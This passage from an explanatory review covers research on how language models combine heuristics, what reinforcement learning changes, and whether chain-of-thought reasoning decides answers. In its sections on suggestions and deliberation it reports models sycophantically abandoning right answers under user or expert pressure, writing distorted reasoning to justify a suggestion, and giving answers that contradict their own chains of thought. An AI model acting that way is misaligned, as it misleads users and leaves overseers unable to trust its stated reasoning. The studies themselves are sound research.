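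The documents that influenced the models' answers to reasoning questions often showed how to do the calculation. Code or mathematics for finding a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. A general procedure would produce this pattern, which mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning.

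The shared influence generally did not extend from one type of mathematics to another. A model may therefore generalize within a task but have to learn each task separately, which would help explain why its reliability varies by domain. The study can't show what happens when a procedure fails, because Ruis and colleagues chose tasks on which the models were at least 80% accurate. They also searched only a sample of the training data. They accept that rare documents outside that sample could have had more influence, but consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

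Influence functions are only partly reliable. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that taught a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. On average, these sentences scored higher than others. But for facts, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both things the fact connects. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one, such as Paris without France. For sentences with words like "himself", a simple keyword search found the right examples every time in the model trained on the most text. Influence functions found them at most 30% of the time in that model, though they did better in models trained on less text.

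A document may therefore rank highly because it shares vocabulary with a question rather than because it teaches the method for answering it. Some of the slope documents could rank highly for this reason, although Ruis and colleagues' control questions make it unlikely that all of them do. Ruis and colleagues also found that removing the most influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data reduced its accuracy more than removing random ones. Sindlinger and colleagues used much smaller models, and earlier research suggests that influence functions pick up more abstract connections in larger ones.

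The document studies support the broad idea that large models both memorize and learn general procedures. They don't test the formula, because they don't measure how well competing strategies fit the training data or how complex those strategies are. Pretraining doesn't set the balance between strategies permanently, since further training, even on unrelated material, changed which kinds of items Tulu 2 miscounted.

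## What reinforcement learning changes

Pretraining leaves a model with several strategies and a rough tendency to use each one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes the model more likely to use the strategies that earn good scores from a checking program.

### From a score to a strategy

GRPO, a common version of this training, compares a group of attempts at the same problem. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out how these rewards become a training signal, called the advantage. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is:

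advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises or lowers the probability of each attempt's tokens in proportion to its advantage. The procedure doesn't identify which step led to the right answer, so a lucky guess gets as much credit as a sound argument.

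If a model attempts a problem eight times and every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains a success only about 8% of the time. Training therefore mostly reinforces strategies that already succeed occasionally.

To see what this does to competing strategies, suppose a model sometimes adds with the quick rule that never carries and sometimes with the schoolbook procedure, which it gets wrong 5% of the time through slips. Let w be the share of attempts that use the quick rule. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each update changes the log-odds of choosing the quick rule in proportion to:

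w × (1 − w) × (accuracy of the quick rule − accuracy of the schoolbook procedure)

Reinforcement learning increases the use of whichever strategy is more accurate on the training problems. If those problems are all prices in whole tens, the quick rule is always right and the schoolbook procedure is right 95% of the time, so the model comes to use the quick rule more often. An increase from 50% to 90% of attempts would raise accuracy on these prices from 97.5% to 99.5% without giving the model any rule for when to carry. If the model used the two strategies in the same proportions on sums that require a carry, its accuracy there would fall from 47.5% to 9.5%.

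Training on both kinds of sum could produce such a rule. If the network can distinguish the two kinds, the quick rule's share can rise on one and fall on the other.

### Matching the strategy to the problem

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found in *Select and Improve* that reinforcement learning can do this. They used arithmetic on a dial with 11 positions and replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols, so a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, could not rely on familiar sums. Evaluation problems gave a starting number and a series of operations and asked for the result. Inversion problems gave the result instead and asked for the starting number. The model could work forward through the operations, which suits evaluation, or undo them from the end, which suits inversion.

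The researchers first trained the model on solutions that used one of the two strategies at random. It solved only about 80% of problems, because it often picked the less suitable strategy. Reinforcement learning on longer problems raised its accuracy to at least 95% on both types of problem, mainly because the model began to match the strategy to the problem. A model trained only on forward solutions also started at about 80%, but levelled off at about 60% on the longer problems and barely improved on inversion.

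The model became nearly perfect even when 90% of the training problems were evaluation problems and 10% were inversion problems. It then reasoned forward about 90% of the time. Without the inversion problems, the rewards would not have favored continuing to work backward.

The two types of problem were also easy to tell apart, because one included the question "What is the result?" and the other "What is x?" The car-wash question has no such wording to signal its unstated requirement. Reinforcement learning can teach a model when to use a strategy, but this experiment is evidence of that only when the training problems include both types and the prompt clearly distinguishes them.

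### Rewards that contain no information

If rewards improve a model by indicating which answers are right, random rewards should not help. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Before the reinforcement learning, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
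|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Much of the gain came from writing code more often. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers and then predicted the code's output, since it could not run it. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Averaged over the rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems where the model switched from words to code.

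The switch to code explains only part of the gain from random rewards. If both strategies had kept their original accuracy, using code 95.6% of the time would have produced less than half of that gain, raising overall accuracy only to about 59%. Shao and colleagues note that other useful behaviors also became more common, such as not repeating the same text.

They also tested the strategy directly by making models begin their responses with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but fell from 36.8% to 15.2% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Code is therefore a good strategy only for a model that can predict what the code will do. Random rewards don't depend on whether a model can do this, and they mostly failed to help the Llama and OLMo 2 models and made some of them worse.

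Informative rewards can instead make a model use less code. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92% of its answers, although it was right 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without. Nearly all of its improvement came from answering in words instead. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found a similar contrast on logic puzzles, where correct rewards made the same model use less code but random rewards had no clear effect.

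Random rewards should push each strategy up as often as down, so it is still puzzling that they have a consistent direction. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, a limit on how far an update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% of the current probability in either direction. For a token with a probability of 90%, the upper limit would be 108%, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit, 72%, can block a change. Random pushes would therefore tend to make likely tokens even likelier. Without clipping, chance determined whether the model improved or got worse.

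*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives a different explanation, that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On new problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo.

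Memorisation can't explain every gain from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and versions of OLMo 2 7B saved at different points in its training. The version from the end of the main pretraining stage solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised this by an average of 79.5 percentage points, and random rewards by only 4.3. The version saved soon after the developers switched to more specialised training text started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised this by an average of 26.8 points.

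Four of the eight runs produced most of that average gain. At 12 different times in this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points only three times. Random rewards are thus an unreliable way to train a model, but they can bring out a skill that is almost ready for use.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The instruction alone seems to have prompted a mathematical style of answer, which the random rewards then strengthened in some runs.

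*Checking the Checkers* considers the cause unsettled, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and settings. The explanations are also compatible, since clipping could strengthen whatever a model already tends to do, whether that is writing code, recalling a published answer or setting out its steps.

### Selecting strategies or building new ones

Researchers disagree about whether correct rewards, too, only reinforce strategies the model already has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this mainly with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If training only makes existing strategies more likely, the original model should catch up with the trained one when it gets enough attempts.

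The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version did when each had 128 attempts per problem.

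Training can raise a model's average accuracy while making some problems nearly impossible for it to solve. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training changes these rates to 80% and 0.01%, average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 16% to 40%, but the chance of solving the second problem in 256 attempts falls to about 2.5%.

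Yue and colleagues also found that the original model already gave fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions (distillation) increased the number of problems it could solve even with many attempts.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained models did better at every k. But luck probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, which also appears in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes all the tests. Yue and colleagues had also read an original model's solutions to the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

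More recent results for ordinary reinforcement learning fit the claim that it mainly selects among strategies the model already has. Cai and colleagues found that it lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models. They then added three rounds of training in which a teacher model supplied solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models. A little outside help can therefore make hard problems usable for reinforcement learning, but the result doesn't show that rewards alone would have produced the missing strategies.

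The best evidence that rewards can build a new procedure comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). The researchers trained a small network from scratch to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the string "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". A network could save a step by turning "bae" directly into "a", but the pretraining data contained no such shortcuts.

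Reinforcement learning then rewarded the network for reducing long strings to the right letter within 256 tokens. On many problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens to fit this limit. Before this training, the network solved 17.5% of 80 test problems in 1,024 attempts and none of the 32 hardest. Afterwards, it reliably solved hard problems within 16 attempts. During training, it first got better at the basic rules, then combined them into valid shortcuts, and later reused those shortcuts on other problems.

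This is a new procedure in a meaningful sense, though the token limit makes the improvement look larger. With more tokens, the original network might have solved some of the hard problems by the ordinary route. Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar result for the language model Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits. After training, it found valid shortcuts within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before.

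Learning from failures was important. The researchers compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which discards failed attempts and trains the model to imitate the successful ones. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it produced many more invalid shortcuts. The reason is that GRPO changes the probability of a habit roughly in proportion to:

share of successful attempts with the habit − share of failed attempts with the habit

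If an invalid shortcut appears in one of four successes and three of four failures, the difference in frequency is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model only on the successes, so the model learns the shortcut from the one that contains it.

Reinforcement learning may create new abilities by selecting among those a model already has. Suppose a solution requires four steps, and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will find the whole solution once in 10,000 attempts on average, so 1,024 attempts will usually all fail. If training on easier problems raises each step to 60%, the model will find the solution 13% of the time and will probably succeed within 16 attempts. The training adds no new steps, but it lets the model solve a problem that it almost never could before.

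Training length may explain some of the disagreement. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies in runs of 500 to 1,000 steps, while the shortcuts in the string experiment began to spread only after about 5,000. The steps are not directly comparable, but a short run could easily end before new combinations become common. Commercial developers train for much longer than most academic researchers can, so the academic results may underestimate what reinforcement learning does in the strongest models.

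### How far the gains extend

A combination of steps learned on some problems can help with others. Qwen3-4B applied its shortcuts to circuits with different variables and learned one type of shortcut that the training problems never required. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which solving the second required the answer to the first. These models did better on chains of three problems than models trained on single problems.

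These extensions are within one kind of task, and a model may be ready to learn one task but not another. When an early pretraining checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B was trained with correct rewards, it reached 97.5% on questions that required looking up invented facts, but only 8.5% on arithmetic. The same training method can therefore widen the gap between two domains if the model has the necessary parts for only one of them.

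The strategy a model chooses may also depend on how a problem is worded. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept writing code when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, but stopped when they retold the problems as different stories. Increasing the use of code on standard problems might not help with the retold ones.

Problems in mathematics and code have a clear right answer, but much everyday reasoning involves choosing between several possible explanations. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested whether models trained with verifiable rewards are also good at making that choice. They invented families of creatures with made-up names, hid some facts about them, and asked models for hypotheses to explain a set of observations, which required both induction and abduction.

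The researchers counted a set of hypotheses as valid if it explained everything, and also scored how economical it was:

quality = average uses per hypothesis in the model's set / average uses per hypothesis in the simplest set

Here, each time a hypothesis helps explain an observation counts as one use, and a set that leaves any observation unexplained scores zero. In one example, the simplest set includes the hypothesis that all rodents are mammals. A clumsier set replaces this with separate hypotheses for rats and squirrels, and adds an unnecessary one about cats. The clumsier set has five hypotheses with 10 uses, or 2 each, while the simplest has three with 9 uses, or 3 each, so the clumsier set scores 2/3, or 0.67.

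GPT-5.4, added in a later version of the paper, and o3 both did better than Llama 3 70B. On simple problems, their hypotheses were nearly always valid. But they found the simplest explanation less often, and their success at this fell faster as the families grew more complex. Sun and Saparov describe the benefit of reasoning techniques as moderate. However, GPT-5.4 and o3 differ from Llama in much more than reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

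A reward for valid explanations would not necessarily close this gap, because the clumsy set and the simplest one would both earn the full reward. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, raised Qwen3-4B's rate of finding the simplest explanation by 11 points on the simplest families, but by only 1.5 points on the most complex.

### Training for consistency

Ordinary rewards score each answer separately and don't require consistency between answers, so a model that has learned to solve a problem in one wording may still fail when the wording changes. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured this failure in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* and then tried to eliminate it through training.

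Researchers generated logic problems and rewrote the rules in equivalent forms. For example, "if Carlos is good at soccer, he joins the club" becomes "either Carlos is not good at soccer, or he joins the club." Other rewrites added double negations or rearranged "and", "or" and "not". OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B changed their answers on 21.1% to 37.5% of problems when the rewritten version mixed these forms. This was about 20 percentage points more than when the researchers reran the original problems.

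Some of the effect may be due to difficulty, since accuracy fell by up to 20 points and the rewritten sentences are awkward. Liu and colleagues therefore compared two rewritten versions. Qwen3-Next-80B still changed its answer on 19.2% of problems, compared with 2.6% between repeated runs. For o3, changes from right to wrong (12.5%) were only slightly more common than changes from wrong to right (10.8%). If the versions had differed only in difficulty, most changes would have gone in one direction.

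Explaining the equivalences in the prompt hardly helped. Accuracy rose from 67.7% to 70.4% in Gemini and fell from 66.9% to 66.1% in Qwen.

The LoGIST method gives the language model a representation of a problem's logic that doesn't depend on the wording. A program turns each problem into a decision diagram that branches on whether each relevant fact is true, taking the facts in a fixed order. Logically equivalent problems produce the same diagram. A separate small network converts the diagram into a list of numbers, which the language model can use while it reads the text.

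Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B only on rules in "if … then" form and tested it on the rewritten forms. They compared supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning with GRPO and PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. The table shows how often the model's answer changed, averaged over the four types of rewriting.

| Training method | Without LoGIST | With LoGIST |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20% | 16% |
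| PPO | 31% | 15% |
| GRPO | 36% | 20% |

The gains therefore extend to forms of rewording the model had not trained on. This is partly by design, because the program that draws the diagram has already removed the difference between the forms. The language model still has to use the diagram, and evidently does so only in part. Both versions of a problem have the same diagram, so the remaining inconsistency must come from the wording or from random variation. After supervised fine-tuning, putting the diagram in the prompt as text raised inconsistency on the mixed rewrites from 19.0% to 21.3%.

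Without LoGIST, the models trained by reinforcement learning were less consistent than the one trained by supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. The comparison doesn't include the untrained model, so reinforcement learning may have reduced consistency or supervised fine-tuning may have increased it. The reinforcement learning models scored 70% to 71% on the original form and 62% to 63% on the mixed rewrites, compared with 68% and 64% for the supervised model. This difference may not hold across models, because in the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy fell by 5 to 6 points on the rewrites with all three training methods.

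Better consistency also improved accuracy only modestly. With GRPO, LoGIST cut inconsistency on the mixed rewrites from 37.1% to 16.6%, but raised accuracy on them from 62.7% to 66.8%. Given the accuracy on the original problems, these figures imply that Llama gave the same wrong answer to both versions of at least 17% of problems with LoGIST, up from at most 15% without it.

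## Whether reasoning step by step resolves the conflict

Training changes how often a model uses each strategy, but a model that writes a chain of thought can also change its approach within a single answer. It can write down both considerations, work out what follows from them, find a contradiction and revise its first idea.

In the earlier comparison of 110 cm with 1.2 m, the number rule outweighed the unit rule by 0.5 units of log-odds, so the model chose the wrong answer, 110 cm, 62% of the time. A chain of thought might instead go like this:

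1. 110 is more than 1.2, but a metre is longer than a centimetre.
2. These point to different answers, so convert: 1.2 m is 120 cm.
3. 120 cm is more than 110 cm.
4. The answer is 1.2 m.

If the third line subtracts 5 from that lead, the total is −4.5 and the probability of 110 cm falls to 1%. The misleading cue still favors 110 cm, but the conversion has added a stronger cue against it.

A wrong cue could still determine the first line. The model might write "110 is more than 1.2, so 110 cm is longer", and the rest of the chain would then build on that mistake. A wrong cue could also determine the fourth line, even after correct reasoning, because the prompt is still part of the input. If the user had written "I'm sure it's 110 cm" and this added 6, the total would be +1.5. The model would then follow a correct conversion with the wrong answer 82% of the time.

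### Where more reasoning helps

Chain of thought reduced belief bias on syllogisms, but asking for it barely changed models' selectivity on questions like the car-wash one. Its value seems to depend on what the model is missing. That would fit Kelly and colleagues' finding that it helped less on visual questions than on text and symbolic ones. If a model misreads a label of 1.2 m as 1.0 m, correctly converting that to 100 cm still leads to the wrong answer.

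Step-by-step reasoning can help models answer questions about images when the calculation is the hard part. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) tested models on diagram questions that required different amounts of computation. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 33 percentage points lower on the hardest class than on the easiest classes when it did little thinking, but only 17 points lower with a high thinking setting. Some questions had very large numbers as answers. Models and settings that used ten times as many tokens could handle answers roughly 2,000 to 3,500 times as large before their accuracy fell below half, though this estimate has a wide margin of error.

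OpenAI's o3 did not benefit in the same way when it counted lists. When Ríos-García and colleagues raised its reasoning effort, its accuracy stayed about the same and the gap between its best and worst classes of item tended to widen, although a summary in the same paper says the gap did not change. Extra tokens can supply the additional computation that the hardest diagram questions need, but a list of chemical names takes no more counting than an equally long list of cities. A higher effort setting also lets o3 write more without ensuring that it numbers the items one by one, so it may have kept estimating.

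Zhou and colleagues compared prompts on their pairs of logically equivalent problems. The table shows how many percentage points each result changed when a prompt with no worked examples asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Right on both | Different answers | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | +6.8 | +8.8 | −15.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | +3.2 | +3.7 | −6.9 |
| o4-mini | +0.9 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
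| DeepSeek Chat | −0.6 | +2.4 | −1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.3 | +5.0 | −1.7 |

Five of the six models became less consistent, but this isn't always a sign of worse reasoning. DeepSeek Reasoner gave different answers to the two versions more often, but it also got both right more often and gave the same wrong answer to both much less often. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, became less consistent and less accurate.

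DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini write a chain of thought whether or not the prompt asks for one, so for these two models the comparison measures only the effect of asking. DeepSeek Reasoner still changed more than any other model. The wording of a prompt can evidently affect how a model reasons as well as whether it does.

Worked examples with written-out reasoning helped more than a bare request to reason. Compared with the plain prompt, they raised the share of pairs that a model got right on both versions by 2.6 to 19.9 points in all six models. They also reduced inconsistency in GPT-5.2 from 23.1% to 18.6%, though Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek Chat still became less consistent. Examples may help more because they show the model what kind of steps to take.

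### Choosing the next step

Heuristics can also influence which step a model writes next. Aoki, Kudo and colleagues studied this in *First Heuristic Then Rational* (2024), using problems about how many apples people have. In one example, Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter. To find how many Judy has, a model needs only Peggy's and Walter's numbers, but "Judy's mother" shares a name with the question.

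When Aoki and colleagues added an irrelevant statement to school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4 used it more often if it contained a name from the question. The rate rose from 18% to 58% for PaLM 2 and from 21% to 36% for GPT-4.

Aoki and colleagues then tested where in a chain of reasoning the models rely on heuristics. They gave the models the correct steps so far in a five-step problem and recorded whether the next step used the statement needed for the solution or a matched distractor. The models chose the distractor more often when they were further from the answer, typically in more than half of cases. The trend was clearest in PaLM 2 and GPT-4. They conclude that the models could plan only a few steps ahead and relied on heuristics when the goal was too far away.

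An irrelevant step does little harm in these problems, since a model can work out how many apples Judy's mother has and still find Judy's total. An early step that commits the model to an answer can do more harm. All four models in the experiment also predate o1 and later reasoning models, which write much longer chains and can abandon a bad start. The result is therefore better evidence about prompted reasoning in 2023 and early 2024 than about current systems.

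### When someone suggests an answer

A suggestion from a user or an expert can conflict with the model's own answer. Researchers call excessive agreement with the user sycophancy. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tested whether reasoning reduces it. They asked six models questions with and without a suggested answer, which came from either the user or "a Stanford professor". On questions with a right answer, the suggestion was always wrong.

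The table shows how often a model that had been right without the suggestion switched to the suggested answer.

| Model | User, answering directly | User, with reasoning | Professor, answering directly | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 8% | 84% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% | 77% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 25% | 51% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 14% | 50% | 23% |
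| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 16% | 25% |

Reasoning helped every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave in more often. All six models gave in more often on questions without a single right answer, such as everyday moral dilemmas.

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, found the opposite effect. They gave nine models two-option questions along with a claim that experts or most people favoured one option. When the claim was misleading, the models abandoned 32% of their right answers to factual questions if they didn't write out their reasoning and 47% if they did. On moral questions, the figure rose from 37% to 51%.

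Kim and Flanigan also tested helpful nudges, because a model that ignores everyone can't accept a valid correction. They measured how well the models told the two apart:

compliance asymmetry = share of wrong answers corrected after a helpful nudge ÷ share of right answers abandoned after a misleading one

A value of 1 means a model gives in to both equally often. With reasoning, the average fell from 1.58 to 1.18 on factual questions and stayed close to 1 on moral ones. The models became more responsive to pressure but no better at judging when to accept it.

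The choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement between the two papers. About 40% of the questions with right answers in Feng and colleagues' test were mathematics problems, where a model can calculate an answer without relying on the suggestion. Kim and Flanigan used common misconceptions and questions from the humanities and social sciences, where there is less to calculate. With only two options, any change of answer also counts as following the suggestion, so reasoning could raise the measured rates of following it partly by making answers more variable.

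Much of the increase on moral questions also came from one very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, which went from abandoning 12% of its right answers to abandoning 91%. Without it, the average would have risen only from 40% to 46%. Three of the nine models gave in less often when they reasoned, although the paper's text says only two did.

The moral results have another weakness. A "right" answer here is one that matches the benchmark's label, and the models' first answers did so only 50.3% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. If a model's own answers are unrelated to the labels, it cannot distinguish helpful nudges from misleading ones. We would then expect an asymmetry near 1, even from a model that reasons carefully about morality.

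### Where the reasoning goes wrong

Kim and Flanigan also classified 500 chains of thought, half factual and half moral, in which a model had followed a misleading nudge. In 34.8% of the factual cases, the chain reached the right conclusion but the final answer followed the nudge, as in the fourth line of the example about lengths. This failure was more common when the nudge appealed to majority opinion (42%) than when it appealed to experts (27%).

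The nudge distorted the reasoning itself in most of the other factual cases, or 62.8% of all factual cases. On moral questions, this happened in 81.6% of cases, and the model reached the right conclusion before answering otherwise in only 16.0%. A reader can catch a mismatch between reasoning and answer by comparing the two, but distorted reasoning is harder to catch because it supports the answer. These figures cover only failures, so they don't show how often reasoning helped a model resist the nudge.

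Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern in three open models. When a model gave in to a suggestion on a question with a right answer, the most common problem was that it argued for one answer, or none, and then switched to the suggested one. Less often, it made a calculation error or invented a fact that supported the suggestion. On questions without a right answer, it usually listed the advantages of the suggested option and ignored its drawbacks.

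These chains were also hard to recognise by their style, because a suggestion in the prompt made little difference to their length, vocabulary, sentence structure or tone. Reasoning can therefore make a model follow such suggestions less often while making the remaining cases look better justified.

### Conflicts that the answer doesn't mention

A model may also settle a conflict without mentioning it in its response to the user. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and medium-sized models two opposing roles in the same prompt, such as buyer and seller or risk-seeking and risk-averse. The prompt gave both roles equal authority and included no rule for choosing between them.

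When asked whether the roles were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96% of responses. They called the roles incompatible in a third of responses and mentioned a tension in most of the rest. But when the models had an ordinary task, such as advising someone on whether to bet a day's income on a horse race, they called the roles incompatible in only 7% of responses, mentioned a tension in 43%, and mentioned neither in 50%.

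In 45% of task responses, the models followed one role and dropped the other. They compromised in 30%, dealt with the two roles separately in 23%, and refused in 2%. Even the compromises often favoured one side. When the roles were buyer and seller, 62% of the compromises leaned towards the buyer.

How the prompt combined the roles also affected the outcome. Lee and colleagues measured this with the total variation distance, which is the share of responses that would have to move to another category for two sets of results to match:

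distance = ½ × sum over categories of |share in the first set − share in the second set|

The average distance between three ways of combining the roles was 0.283, compared with only 0.032 between paraphrases of one of them. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because a prompt that says "As a buyer" and then "As a seller" seems to call for two separate answers.

The gap between 96% and 50% could arise without the models concealing anything. Asking whether two roles are compatible draws attention to the conflict, while someone who wants advice about a bet may not want an account of the prompt. But if a developer wrote the prompt, the user can learn only from the model that the opposite advice would have fitted it equally well. Lee and colleagues scored only the visible answers, so a model might have considered the conflict in reasoning that the user never sees.

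### Deliberation or justification

Some researchers think a model works out its answer through the steps it writes in its chain of thought, while others think the network has already computed the answer and the written steps only justify it.

Step-by-step reasoning can't only be a justification for an answer the model has already chosen, because it changes the answers. Qwen2.5 7B resisted the professor far more often when it reasoned. However, this doesn't prove that the meaning of the text matters, because each extra token also gives the network another round of computation. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 paper by William Merrill and colleagues at New York University, which found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought.

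Other experiments in the same article also weaken the case that a model's answer depends on the steps it writes. Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct chains with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model's performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. Weiyan Shi and colleagues found that 30% to 60% of the steps in open reasoning models had little effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of the steps barely reduced accuracy. But the same figures imply that 40% to 70% of the steps had more than a minimal effect, which is evidence that part of the text matters.

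Feng and colleagues provide some evidence of how a model's preference develops as it writes. They divided each chain into ten equal parts and measured the model's lean at each point:

lean = score of the answer it gave without the suggestion − score of the suggested answer

They used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer, to read these scores inside the network. When a prompt contained a suggestion, the lean tended to be towards it before the model had written anything. As the chain progressed, the lean moved away from the suggestion if reasoning led the model to resist one it had accepted when answering directly, and towards it if the model gave in.

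Part of this pattern is unavoidable because Feng and colleagues grouped the chains by their final answers, so the lean had to end up on the matching side. A chain that only justified the suggestion could also strengthen the lean towards it. Cases where the lean reversed and the model resisted the suggestion are better evidence of deliberation, since the model did not simply defend its initial preference.

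Even so, most of these successful chains never mentioned the suggestion, and they analysed the suggested option no more closely than usual. As in the example about lengths, the models seem to have worked through the problem until the result outweighed the suggestion, without deliberately rejecting the suggestion as misleading.

Sometimes the chain reaches the right conclusion and the model then gives the wrong answer. These cases make more sense if the chain is one influence among several and the nudge can still outweigh it at the last step. They don't fit either reading well, because a chain that determined the answer would have made it right, and a chain that was a justification would have supported the answer the model gave.

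Changing the chain is a more direct test than reading it. In the example about lengths, a researcher could replace "120 cm" with "102 cm" and let the model continue. If it then chose 110 cm, the written number must have influenced the answer. If it still chose 1.2 m, the written number might not have affected the answer, or the model might have detected the error, so the researcher would need to check whether it corrected the number.

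On questions of judgement, where there is no number to change, researchers can reverse the suggestion instead. If a model argues just as confidently for whichever side the professor supports, the argument probably doesn't decide the answer. But an expert's opinion can be legitimate evidence, so a changed answer alone doesn't prove that the reasoning is a pretence. The change is more suspicious if the chain of reasoning leaves the opinion out and bases the new answer on other considerations.

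Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning encourages faithful chains of thought. A reward that depends only on the final answer does not penalize a misleading account of how the model reached it.

Bubeck takes the chains more literally. In May 2026, OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model was "reasoning like a human would" and pointed to the chain of thought that OpenAI had published. Some of what the model wrote almost certainly affected its answer, because it is hard to see how a network could produce a long, original proof without using intermediate results. But the published document was a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't release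 the raw chains of their reasoning models, so outside researchers can't test whether changing a step would change the answer.

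## Checks from outside the model, and questions that have none

A model that chooses badly between conflicting heuristics can still produce reliable results if a verifier rejects its wrong answers. A verifier is a procedure outside the model that checks whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker or a test suite. The model can generate many candidate answers, some from the right heuristic and some from the wrong one, and keep those that pass.

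If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, the pass@k formula gives a 99% chance that 90 independent attempts include at least one success (1 − 0.95^90). But this helps only if a verifier can recognise the right answer, since an answer picked at random from the 90 would still be right only 5% of the time. More attempts also can't help if a misleading heuristic determines the answer every time, because the verifier then has no right answer to find.

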